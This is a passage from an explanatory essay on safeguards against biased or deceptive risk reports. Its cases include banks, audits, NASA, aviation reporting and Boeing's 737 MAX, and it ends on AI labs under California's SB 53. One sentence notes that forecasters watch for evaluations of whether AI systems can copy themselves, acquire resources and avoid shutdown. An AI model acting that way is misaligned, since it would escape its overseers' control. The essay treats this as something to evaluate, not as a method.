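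Null results can also become more common without a new registration rule. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials published in leading journals. The share with no significant result on the main outcome rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025, when registration was already standard. The first period contains only five trials, so the rise could be due to chance, but registration may not explain the whole change in heart research either.

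### Separating analysts from bankers

A large organization can also try to separate judgment from financial stake internally. In the 1990s, US investment banks employed analysts, who recommended shares to investors, and bankers, who sought business from the companies that issued those shares. A harsh recommendation could lose the bank a client. In 2003, ten large banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that this conflict had corrupted their research.

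The settlement barred bankers from influencing analysts' pay or choosing which companies they covered, and it kept analysts out of meetings to win new clients. The banks also had to pay independent firms for research and offer it to their customers for five years.

In 2009, Ohad Kadan, Leonardo Madureira and colleagues compared recommendations before and after the settlement and related rules. Before the reforms, analysts had been more likely to issue favorable recommendations on their own bank's clients. This difference then disappeared, but the analysts were still reluctant to issue unfavorable recommendations on those clients. Bankers could no longer reward a favorable report, but the analysts still worked for a bank that wanted to keep its clients.

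In a more informative comparison, Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Mike Stegemoller found in 2017 that favoritism toward clients fell substantially at banks that had signed the settlement but persisted at other banks, although stock exchanges and industry regulators had imposed similar conflict-of-interest rules on all of them. Changes in the stock market are unlikely to explain the improvement, because both groups went through them.

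It is less clear that separation alone reduced the bias. The banks that signed had also just paid large fines, suffered embarrassing publicity and accepted terms that a court could enforce. Their analysts and managers may have feared another scandal. As in Gujarat, independence and the threat of detection were introduced at the same time.

### When the evaluator is independent only on paper

Gujarat's old audit system had several apparent safeguards, but misreporting was still widespread because each factory chose its own auditors and almost nobody checked the readings. The rules limited an audit team to 15 factories a year and a firm to three consecutive years at the same factory. Auditors also needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for a false report.

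Moore, Tetlock and colleagues proposed several reforms for financial auditors, including forced rotation and changes to who hires and dismisses the auditor. The old Gujarat rules had rotation without those other changes, and the evidence suggests that rotation does little by itself. It ends an auditor's close relationship with one client, but an auditor who must soon find new clients benefits even more from a reputation for leniency.

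Trial registration can be similarly superficial if nobody enforces it. According to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, only 36% of completed trials that began in 2007 had posted their results on the main US registry, and the share was lower for earlier years. Naming the main outcome in advance does little to protect readers if the researcher never reports it.

The hope of repeat work can undermine an expert's independence. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Günter Strobl and Han Xia of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. A flat fee for each rating would not remove this incentive, because the agency would still want the next contract.

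Evaluators appointed by another body still hope for repeat work, but they now want to please that body instead. A regulator that has publicly promised to approve a product quickly, or to be tough on an industry, may also prefer a particular answer. Randomly assigning evaluators from a list of qualified candidates avoids this better than letting an official choose, provided the official can't quietly drop unwelcome evaluators from the list.

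### What an outsider may not know

Replacing the people who know a product best can reduce bias but increase other errors. Statisticians express this trade-off as:

average squared error = bias² + random error²

Here, random error is the typical spread of an assessor's estimates around their own average. Suppose the engineer's estimates are consistently 4 percentage points too low and vary by only 1 point. An outsider has no bias, but knows less about the product, and the outsider's estimates vary by 5 points:

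- Engineer: 4² + 1² = 17
- One outsider: 0² + 5² = 25
- Average of three outsiders: 25 ÷ 3 ≈ 8

One outsider is less accurate than the biased engineer, but the average of three outsiders is more accurate. Averaging reduces random error but not a bias that everyone shares, so this advantage depends on the outsiders making independent errors. That is unlikely if they all rely on the same incomplete file from the company.

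Stock research provides some evidence of this trade-off. In 2007, Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy and Brett Trueman compared recommendations from before the settlement took effect. Shares that independent research firms recommended buying outperformed the investment banks' buy recommendations by almost 8 percentage points a year. But the banks gave better advice on which shares to hold or sell. Their analysts apparently knew a lot, and investors could trust them more when their advice went against their employer's interests.

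Kadan and colleagues also found that recommendations became less informative overall after the reforms. One possible reason is that many banks replaced their five-grade rating scales with three grades, which made it harder to distinguish a good company from an excellent one. Separation may also have cut analysts off from colleagues who understood the companies. The study does not establish how much each factor mattered.

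The harder a product is to test from outside, the more an evaluator needs internal records and conversations with staff. Gujarat's auditors needed less of this access, because anyone with the right equipment can sample wastewater. Some AI labs now place outside evaluators within the company to give them access to records and staff. An evaluator who works alongside the staff learns more, but may also come to see the product as they do.

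A rating agency can sometimes reduce commercial pressure without losing expertise. Duflo and colleagues cite research by John Griffin and Dragon Tang on a single agency where one team rated complex debt products for clients and another monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team's judgments were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The monitors may also have benefited from newer information, so their distance from clients may not explain the whole difference.

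### Beliefs that outlast the fee

Removing a financial stake does not remove the views that led someone into a profession. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. Those who strongly opposed capital punishment were more willing to work for the defense and more likely to refuse such cases altogether. Those who supported it were more willing to take the cases, regardless of who asked.

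A court that appointed neutral experts from the psychologists willing to do this work could therefore get a group that supported the death penalty more than the profession as a whole does, even though the experts would have no financial reason to favor either side. Choosing at random among the willing psychologists would not help, because that group would already be slanted.

Employers can also shape experts' professional outlook. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarizes a survey of 109 experts who assess sex offenders. Those who usually worked for the defense favored reporting the same score in ways that made the risk look lowest. Experts who worked for state agencies, which are supposed to be neutral, reported risk more like prosecution experts than defense experts. The survey can't show whether the agencies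 changed these experts' views or hired people who already held them.

The same could happen with a new technology if almost everyone qualified to assess it has trained at the companies that build it. Suppose such people tend to believe a risk is 6% when the evidence supports 10%. If a regulator chose three of them by lottery, paid them from a public fund and forbade them to work for the company again, their average estimate would still be about 6%.

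## Does adversarial review catch errors that insiders sincerely hold?

An evaluator with no stake in a claim can still share the engineer's mistake. Adversarial review may catch it because the reviewer earns credit for showing that the claim is wrong, whereas a neutral evaluator weighs the evidence on both sides. An employee can do this job, and an outsider's independence doesn't mean they will try to disprove the claim.

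In the earlier example of 100 trial runs, a neutral reviewer might agree with the engineer's reasons for discarding four of the ten failures and accept the 6% figure. An adversarial reviewer would also look for faulty runs among the 90 successes. Discarding 36 of those could bring the estimate back to 10% (6 failures in 60 runs). But this reviewer might go too far and restore all ten failures while still discarding the 36 successes, which gives 10 failures in 64 runs, or about 16%. Someone neutral still has to decide between the engineer's figure and the reviewer's.

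People are better at finding flaws in an argument when they think it is someone else's. In 2016, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues had people solve logic problems and explain their answers, then showed them some of their own explanations as if another person had written them. More than half of those who did not notice rejected their own argument, and they did so more often when it was wrong.

| Form of review | How it works | Main weakness |
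|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | A group member argues against the favored view, whatever they believe | Colleagues know it is a role |
| Red team | A team tries to make the product or plan fail | It can only test what it can reach |
| Formal dissent | Staff who disagree can take their objection to a higher level | Someone has to disagree and be willing to say so |
| Opposing experts | Each side hires an expert to attack the other's case | Both experts may be biased |
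| Adversarial collaboration | Opponents agree on a test before seeing the result | It is slow, and there may be no decisive test |

Listing the weaknesses of one's own case, which helped the negotiators in Babcock's experiments, is a version of this that needs no opponent.

### Playing a critic and being one

The management researcher Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocates found that people exposed to one made better judgments than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Many of these experiments also tested dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a second plan on assumptions opposite to those of the first. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that both methods improved group performance compared with relying on unchallenged expert advice.

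It is less clear which method works better outside the laboratory. *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) covers 52 studies published over fifty years. The experiments favored devil's advocates, while case studies of real organizations supported dialectical inquiry. Managers took part in the real cases but not in the experiments, which could explain some of the difference.

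The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that an assigned critic is a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes her account of an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant favored a low amount and learned that at least two others agreed. In some groups, another member argued for a high amount. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted the same arguments for both conditions.

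When participants listed their thoughts about the case afterwards, those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for their original view, whereas those who had faced authentic dissent considered the question more broadly. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it helped to know what the devil's advocate really believed. They compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one who privately agreed with the assigned position, one who privately disagreed, and one whose own view was unknown. Groups with the authentic dissenter produced more and better solutions than any of the others.

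In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that a person can't really argue with someone who is pretending. An advocate playing a role will not be persuaded and has no reason to keep pressing after the meeting.

Nemeth's findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because Schwenk compared devil's advocates with no challenge and Nemeth compared them with real dissenters. An assigned critic seems to be better than none, and a sincere critic seems to be better than an assigned one. However, Nemeth's experiments measured how people thought and what solutions they proposed, not how accurately they estimated risks.

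An experiment by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), tested how people choose evidence more directly. It put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately chosen the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also had a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking mainly information that supported their preference. This matters for risk reports because a biased choice of tests is hard to correct later.

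Assigned and real dissent may also work best together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied groups that repeatedly decided whether to keep investing in a failing course of action. Groups were less prone to do so when their members disagreed at the start and they also used a devil's advocate. The formal role may have made it easier for members to voice doubts they already had.

An organization that wants real dissent has to look for people who disagree. If one in ten qualified people thinks a risk estimate is too low, a randomly chosen panel of three has only a 27% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9^3). Choosing a known critic is more reliable, but critics can be biased too. In 1976, the CIA let Team B, a panel of outsiders picked for their more pessimistic views, challenge its estimates of Soviet military strength. According to the historian Anne Cahn, Team B expected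 the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had fewer than half that many.

Intelligence agencies have used adversarial review for decades but have learned little about how well it works. After it did not foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, US intelligence tried and failed to create a formal devil's advocate, as *Instituting Devil’s Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017) reported that the agencies' structured methods for challenging analysis had still received little systematic evaluation.

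Challenge can also strain relationships within a team. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams could find the best option only by combining facts that different members held. A devil's advocate improved their decisions but increased personal conflict. De Dreu and Weingart note that the benefits of disagreement quickly disappear when conflict becomes intense.

### Agreeing on a test beforehand

Opponents can avoid some of the conflict of adversarial review by designing a test together. In the 1980s, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people work harder toward goals they have helped to set. Latham had found little benefit in his experiments, and Erez had found a large one in hers. With their colleague Edwin Locke mediating, they compared methods and ran new experiments that both accepted. They found that Erez had assigned goals curtly, while Latham had explained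 the reasons for them. Assigned goals worked about as well as goals people had helped to set when the experimenter gave a reason. Latham and Erez had each sincerely drawn too broad a conclusion from a method the other would have questioned.

Agreement is harder to reach when the disputed event lies decades away. In a project the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2024, 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics spent weeks examining each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups identified questions whose answers would bring them closer, such as whether evaluators find before 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

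For an ordinary risk report, the engineer and a critic could agree in advance on how many trials to run, which runs to exclude, and what result would change each person's estimate. The earlier safeguard was to fix the methods in advance, and this one also requires the critic to agree to them. The engineer then can't choose rules that look neutral but favor a low figure, and the critic can't dismiss the test afterwards.

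### Effective challenge in American banks

Banks use statistical models to estimate how much they could lose on loans and investments. A trader whose bets look less risky can make larger ones, so traders have a stake in the model's output. From 2011, US bank supervisors expected banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) set out three requirements for it. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

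- **Incentives:** People who check a model should generally not have built it, use it, or have a stake in whether it passes. Banks can also tie their pay to the quality of their reviews and how critical and unbiased they are.
- **Competence:** Reviewers need the technical skill to analyze the model and should know the business that uses it. They can learn from the developer but shouldn't rely on the developer's word alone.
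- **Influence:** Reviewers need explicit authority to challenge developers and take problems to someone senior enough to fix them. A model with serious defects should be rejected, or used only under tight limits until the bank corrects it.

The supervisors warned that people who use models are less likely to challenge a result that gives them an advantage. This is the self-serving bias Gilovich describes, in which people ask only "Can I believe it?" about conclusions they favor. The supervisors also suggested judging a reviewer's influence by whether the bank has changed models because of past reviews. If a reviewer approves everything, the models may be excellent, but more likely the reviewer has too little power or curiosity.

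JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" losses showed how a bank could fall short of these standards. In early 2012, its Chief Investment Office held huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers default. The office's value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day, had risen above its limit. US Senate investigators reported that analysts had concluded the existing model was too conservative. The office then hurriedly adopted a new one while still over the limit, according to passages in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013).

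The new model cut the office's reported value at risk by about half. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, citing the same investigation, notes that the analyst who built it worked for the traders and had never created such a model before. JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was. The inquiry also found evidence that the bank's model review group had hurried its review under pressure from the business. The trades eventually lost about $6 billion.

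The analysts may have sincerely believed that the old model overstated the risk. Nobody with enough time and authority asked whether they would have examined that model as closely if it had given a lower figure. Running both models side by side against real losses, as supervisors recommended for model changes, would have tested their belief. There was probably deception too. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* reports that managers pressured traders to understate losses by some $660 million over several months. A better model review might not have exposed this.

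In April 2026, US supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge and still calls for reviewers with expertise, independence and enough standing to get a model changed. It no longer recommends linking reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. It also allows a model to be used before validation, with suitable limits or closer monitoring, if the business need is urgent, and traders who have exceeded a limit could easily see their own need that way.

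Supervisors will not criticize a bank simply for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, but the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the agencies plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of them.

### Who can overrule a safety rule at NASA?

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing 81 seconds after launch, and hot gases later entered through the damage (PBS, 2003). Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, so managers had come to see foam strikes as a repair problem.

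During the flight, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The engineers' computer model, which had been calibrated on pieces of debris hundreds of times smaller than the piece that hit the shuttle, predicted serious damage to the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this prediction because they believed the model usually overestimated damage. Managers in effect expected them to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required someone to show that it was safe. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email objecting to the decision not to seek images but never sent it.

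NASA had a separate safety organization, but it depended on the shuttle program for funding and could do little analysis of its own. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident’s Organizational Causes* (2003), safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when better tools were available. They could attend meetings and object, but they had little evidence to support their objections.

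The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control all technical requirements and decide whether to waive any of them. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. The journalist Graham Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." A manager who wanted to fly with a known defect would then have to convince an engineer who gains nothing from an early launch.

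NASA accepted the board's findings and set up an Engineering Safety Center in Virginia that would do its own tests and analysis. NASA first gave the new technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named specialists. Around 2006, it moved much of this authority to engineers at its field centers, whose funding does not come from the programs they check. Separate authorities now cover engineering, safety and crew health. Staff who disagree with a decision can appeal it as far as the head of NASA.

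In 2005, an outside task group accepted NASA's plan for the new authority, but seven of the group's members added a statement sharply criticizing the agency's leadership and lack of rigor. That year, Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modeled how the authority might develop. In some of their simulations, it worked well at first and accidents became rarer, but managers then grew complacent and stopped supporting it.

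The system got a public test in 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned some foam-covered parts. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight succeeded, but that does not show Griffin was right about the risk. Unlike the managers of Columbia's last flight, however, he knew the strongest objections and had a plan in case they were correct.

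In 2024, thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed as it carried two astronauts to the space station. Boeing argued that the capsule could bring them home safely, but NASA decided to return it empty, and NASA's head, Bill Nelson, cited the lessons of Challenger and Columbia. The capsule landed safely. Boeing had a large stake in the capsule being judged safe and may have sincerely believed that it was. NASA could act on its own engineers' doubts without first proving Boeing wrong.

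These cases suggest that reviewers need access to evidence, the capacity to analyze it, authority, and protection to correct a sincere mistake. Columbia's engineers lacked access to images of the wing, and its safety staff lacked the capacity to do their own analysis. JPMorgan's reviewers needed the authority to delay a model until they had finished checking it. Rocha's unsent email shows that someone who fears for their career may stay silent even when they are right. Independent funding and fixed terms can help, as can rewarding well-argued objections that turn out to be wrong, because reviewers will otherwise raise only the objections they are sure will succeed.

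### What a liar can hide from a reviewer

A sincere engineer who discards four failed trials has no reason to destroy the records, so the critic can examine all 100 runs and apply the same standard to each. An engineer who wants to deceive can delete eight failures, leaving two in 92 runs, or about 2%. A critic who sees only those 92 runs could check every calculation and still find nothing wrong. The review might then make the false figure more believable, because readers would assume that a determined opponent had tried to refute it.

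Reviewers can protect themselves by collecting their own data. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The cars passed laboratory tests for years. Then researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from some diesel cars as they drove on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and in 2015 the company admitted installing the software.

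## Can a safeguard against one problem make the other worse?

Safeguards against deception and safeguards against bias both depend on information from inside the company. The threat of punishment for deception can make staff less willing to write down what they know, which leaves an independent evaluator with less information. An evaluator who relies on false company records can also make a lie more convincing.

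### What people stop writing down

Suppose one of the engineer's colleagues writes in an email that the risk is closer to 10% than 6%. The email could help an evaluator find the mistake, but an opposing lawyer could also quote it in court, so even an honest company has a reason to discourage such messages.

A 2008 General Motors training presentation, which US regulators published in 2014, listed dozens of words that some staff were to avoid in writing. Some, such as "deathtrap", would have given a reader little information. But the list also included "defect", "failed" and "safety", and the presentation suggested writing "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Anton Valukas, a lawyer the company hired to investigate its slow recall of faulty ignition switches, reported that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't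 want any.

Liability can also discourage people from correcting honest errors, because a correction can look like an admission of guilt. A penalty that applies only to people who know about a danger gives others a reason not to find out about it.

### Trading punishment for information

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, has tried to solve this problem by promising not to punish people who report mistakes. In its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968), the FAA acknowledged that fear of enforcement might be keeping people from reporting near collisions. For one year, it offered immunity to everyone involved in any reported near collision. According to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980), the FAA later withdrew the immunity, reports fell dramatically, and the agency abandoned the program.

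In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. United Airlines had reported an incident that foreshadowed the crash, but the FAA said it hadn't known what to do with the information, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA started a new reporting program the next year, but pilots' groups distrusted it. In 1976, it therefore asked NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, to collect the reports. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System originally worked like this:

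1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other witness sent NASA a report within days of an incident.
2. NASA checked it for crimes and accidents, and passed any it found to the authorities with the reporter's name.
3. For all other reports, NASA called the reporter if it needed more details, then removed the name, usually aiming to do so within 72 hours.
4. The reporter got back a slip proving that they had filed a report. If the FAA learned of the incident from another source, it would not discipline anyone involved.
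5. NASA looked for patterns across the reports and warned the FAA about hazards.

The number of reports rose about tenfold. The system's designers had expected 2,000 a year, but it received more than 5,000. About 70% contained information about human error. In one case, a controller near Las Vegas cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet at night, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. The report was the second of its kind, and the FAA changed its procedures.

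The FAA had already offered in 1975 to waive discipline, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, so immunity alone doesn't explain the tenfold increase. Reports now went to an organization that couldn't punish anyone, which was probably the important change. Pilots' groups had also agreed to recommend the new system to their members.

In 1979, the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, told Congress that the immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, a period in which the agency completed 324. Bond also complained that one airline was handing out blank forms and telling its pilots to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28% of the blocked cases were blocked because the FAA had not checked with NASA within the 45-day limit.

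A compromise that year limited immunity to the person who filed the report, and only if the FAA had not previously found them in violation of its rules. The FAA could still record a violation, but it couldn't fine the person or suspend their license. The immunity had never covered deliberate violations, so it did relatively little to weaken deterrence against the worst conduct.

Reporting kept growing under the narrower immunity. General Aviation News (2012) put the total at about 60,000 reports a year, and AOPA counted 94,302 in 2017. Easier filing and more flights may explain some of the growth. Linda Connell, who ran the system, said most reports did not involve a violation, which means many people were reporting problems without needing immunity. But a pilot who isn't sure whether they broke a rule may still value the protection.

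### Keeping medical reviews out of court

Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an error to a patient safety organization, and a patient who sues generally can't obtain that analysis. The patient can still obtain the medical records, question the staff and win damages. The law is meant to protect what staff say when trying to learn from an error, without hiding what happened.

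There is less evidence that legal privilege increases reporting. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department reported that hospitals' incident systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed a sample of Medicare patients in 2008. The federal privilege was not yet fully in operation, but almost every state already had some protection for medical peer review. In most of the missed cases, staff had not realized they should report the event. Stronger privilege would not have solved this problem, because the staff weren't trying to hide anything.

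A similar rule for risk reports could protect the colleague's email about a 10% risk from disclosure, but not the test results. This would encourage honest disagreement. But a privilege that covered every doubt would also hide the engineer's private 6% estimate, which may be the only proof that the published 2% was a lie.

### Is silence safer than speech?

A ban on misleading statements about risk, such as the one in California's SB 53, can punish a company only for what it says. Critics argue that even an honest company may therefore say less. Suppose publishing a candid risk report would earn a company $1 million in goodwill but carry a 5% chance of a court challenge costing $40 million. The expected legal cost is $2 million, so the company is $1 million better off saying nothing.

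The main reply is that the law can also require companies to report. If the company would certainly pay $5 million for failing to publish a report, it does better to publish one and accept the legal risk. Protecting reasonable statements made in good faith would reduce that risk.

Mandatory reporting prevents silence only on the questions the law covers. Staff may still avoid discussing risks in interviews or blog posts. A company can also publish a report too vague to be proved false. If the law requires only "a description of significant risks", the engineer's company could write that it takes accidents seriously and has appropriate controls. A requirement to state how many trials the company ran and how many failed would be harder to evade.

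Supporters of such bans also point out that companies already have commercial reasons to avoid talking about disasters, so a ban may add little incentive to stay silent. No one has measured how much voluntary discussion these bans suppress.

### What Boeing told the regulator

Even mandatory reporting can fail if the regulator relies on the company for the facts. Before US airlines could fly Boeing's 737 MAX, the FAA had to decide whether the aircraft met safety standards and how much extra training pilots of older 737s would need. Separate groups made these decisions, and the one that decided on training, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, relied on Boeing's technical pilots to tell it about relevant changes.

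Boeing wanted the group to require only a few hours of training on a computer or tablet, because simulator training would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines. In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), which sets out the events in detail, Boeing accepted responsibility for misleading the group. In a 2014 email, the MAX's chief technical pilot worried that if the FAA required more training, the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders".

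The MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up during certain sharp turns at high speed. To counteract this, Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. In June 2015, Boeing staff told the evaluation group that MCAS could activate only during these turns, which passenger flights do not normally make.

Boeing later expanded MCAS to work across nearly the aircraft's whole speed range, including the low speeds common around takeoff and landing. It told the FAA staff assessing the aircraft's safety about the change but did not tell the evaluation group. In August 2016, the group provisionally agreed to computer-based training.

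That November, the chief technical pilot found MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. Until then the two pilots had made an honest error, but Boeing admitted that they went on to conceal the change. A week later, the chief technical pilot asked the group to leave MCAS out of its report, saying it operated outside normal flight conditions, and he repeated the request in January.

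The group published its report in July 2017 without mentioning MCAS, so airlines' manuals and training materials left it out too. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. According to PBS's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution over 737 Max*, a faulty sensor reading had caused MCAS to push the nose down, and the pilots could not regain control.

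The evaluation group had no financial stake in approving cheap training, but its report gave airlines and pilots a reason to trust Boeing's incomplete account. Another FAA office already had the correct information. The group might have discovered the change by asking that office, even without suspecting that anyone was lying.

Immunity for correcting the record on MCAS might not have been enough, because it would have left the commercial pressure on Boeing in place. A pilot who reports a near collision mainly risks punishment, but Boeing could have lost approval for computer-based training if the record had been corrected.

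### How the Boeing cases ended

Cautious lawyers discourage messages like the ones the pilots wrote, and these messages were important evidence of what the pilots knew. Even so, no one was convicted. Prosecutors charged the chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, with fraud. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS and that he was a scapegoat. In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted him on all four counts it considered. The verdict means that prosecutors did not prove criminal fraud beyond a reasonable doubt, which does not show that the evaluation group had received accurate information.

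Boeing's 2021 settlement of about $2.5 billion included $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families, and a $243.6 million fine. The fine matched Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training, so on its own it would deter only a company that was certain to be caught. The compensation made the settlement much more expensive, but Boeing owed it because two aircraft had crashed, and without the crashes the deception might never have come to light.

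In 2024, the Department of Justice determined that Boeing had breached the settlement by failing to set up an adequate anti-fraud program. Boeing agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy to defraud the United States, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because a diversity policy would have applied to the choice of an outside monitor. The two sides renegotiated for six months and dropped the guilty plea, according to Fortune (2025).

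Instead, prosecutors agreed in May 2025 to drop the charge if Boeing paid or invested another $1.1 billion. They were worried about losing at trial (Fortune, 2025). O'Connor dismissed the case that November. He said the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (FlightGlobal), but that he had no authority to block it for that reason. In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). The families then asked the full appeals court to review the decision (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026).

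### When an evaluator makes a false figure more believable

An evaluator can leave readers worse informed, as the example of the engineer who believes a risk is 6% but reports 2% shows. Suppose readers add 3 percentage points to any figure that comes only from the company, to allow for its stake, but accept an independent evaluator's figure without adjusting it. The true record is ten failures in 100 trials.

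| Safeguard | Records the evaluator sees | Published risk | What readers believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No evaluator | 2% | 5% |
| Perfect penalty for knowing falsehood | No evaluator | 6% | 9% |
| Evaluator, but the company hides eight failures | 2 failures in 92 trials | 2% | 2% |
| Evaluator with every record | 10 failures in 100 trials | 10% | 10% |
| Penalty and evaluator, but the engineer sincerely discards four failures first | 6 failures in 96 trials | 6% | 6% |
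| Penalty and evaluator with every record | 10 failures in 100 trials | 10% | 10% |

Without safeguards, readers are suspicious enough to estimate the risk at 5%. An evaluator who receives the distorted records removes readers' suspicion without correcting the figure, so their estimate falls to 2%. Adding an evaluator to a perfect penalty can also backfire, even though nobody lies, if the evaluator sees only the trials the engineer considers valid. Readers then estimate the risk at 6% instead of 9%.

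The 3-point allowance is arbitrary, and real readers may be more or less skeptical. But the same problem arises whenever readers trust an evaluator's figure more than the evaluator's access justifies. Evaluators can reduce it by stating which records they saw, which they requested but did not receive, and which results they checked themselves.

### Which safeguards help when the cause is unknown?

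Suppose a company reports a 2% risk when the evidence supports 10%. A regulator thinks the company's engineer is equally likely to sincerely believe the 2% figure or to be lying and believe the risk is 10%. Assume that a sincere engineer will hand over all the test records, while a lying one will falsify them if there is no penalty.

| Safeguard | Published risk if the engineer is lying | Published risk if the engineer is sincere | Average shortfall |
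|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect penalty for knowing falsehood | 10% | 2% | 4 points |
| Evaluator who relies on the company's file | 2% | 10% | 4 points |
| Evaluator who runs independent tests | 10% | 10% | 0 points |

If the regulator thought lying was three times as likely as sincere bias, the average shortfall would be 2 points with the penalty and 6 points with the evaluator who relies on the company's file. The choice between these two safeguards therefore depends on the regulator's guess about whether the engineer is lying or sincerely biased. Independent tests work in either case, but real tests are expensive and never perfectly accurate.

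When outsiders can't repeat the tests, a record-keeping rule like the 1977 US law on company accounts could require the company to give the evaluator every result. The engineer could still argue for excluding four failures, but the evaluator would see them and could judge the argument.

A protected way to correct mistakes also helps when no one knows whether a false claim was deliberate or sincere. Honest staff could use it to report an error before they had a reason to hide it. Someone who had lied could use it too, but would have to disclose the truth. The protection should cover disclosing the facts but not any later attempt to hide them, and it should have a short deadline so that people can't wait to see whether they get caught.

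Removing the engineer's financial stake also helps in either case, but it can't recover evidence that someone else in the company has hidden. A company that must hand over complete records of its tests may decide to run fewer of them, so the evaluator needs a say in which tests the company runs before anyone knows the results.

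## What now deters AI labs from misstating risk on purpose?

AI labs that lie about the dangers of their models can face penalties under a few new AI laws and under older laws against unfair business practices and securities fraud. The most direct rule is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

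The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that train general-purpose AI models using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. Whenever it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The law lets companies set their own safety standards.

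### What SB 53 bans

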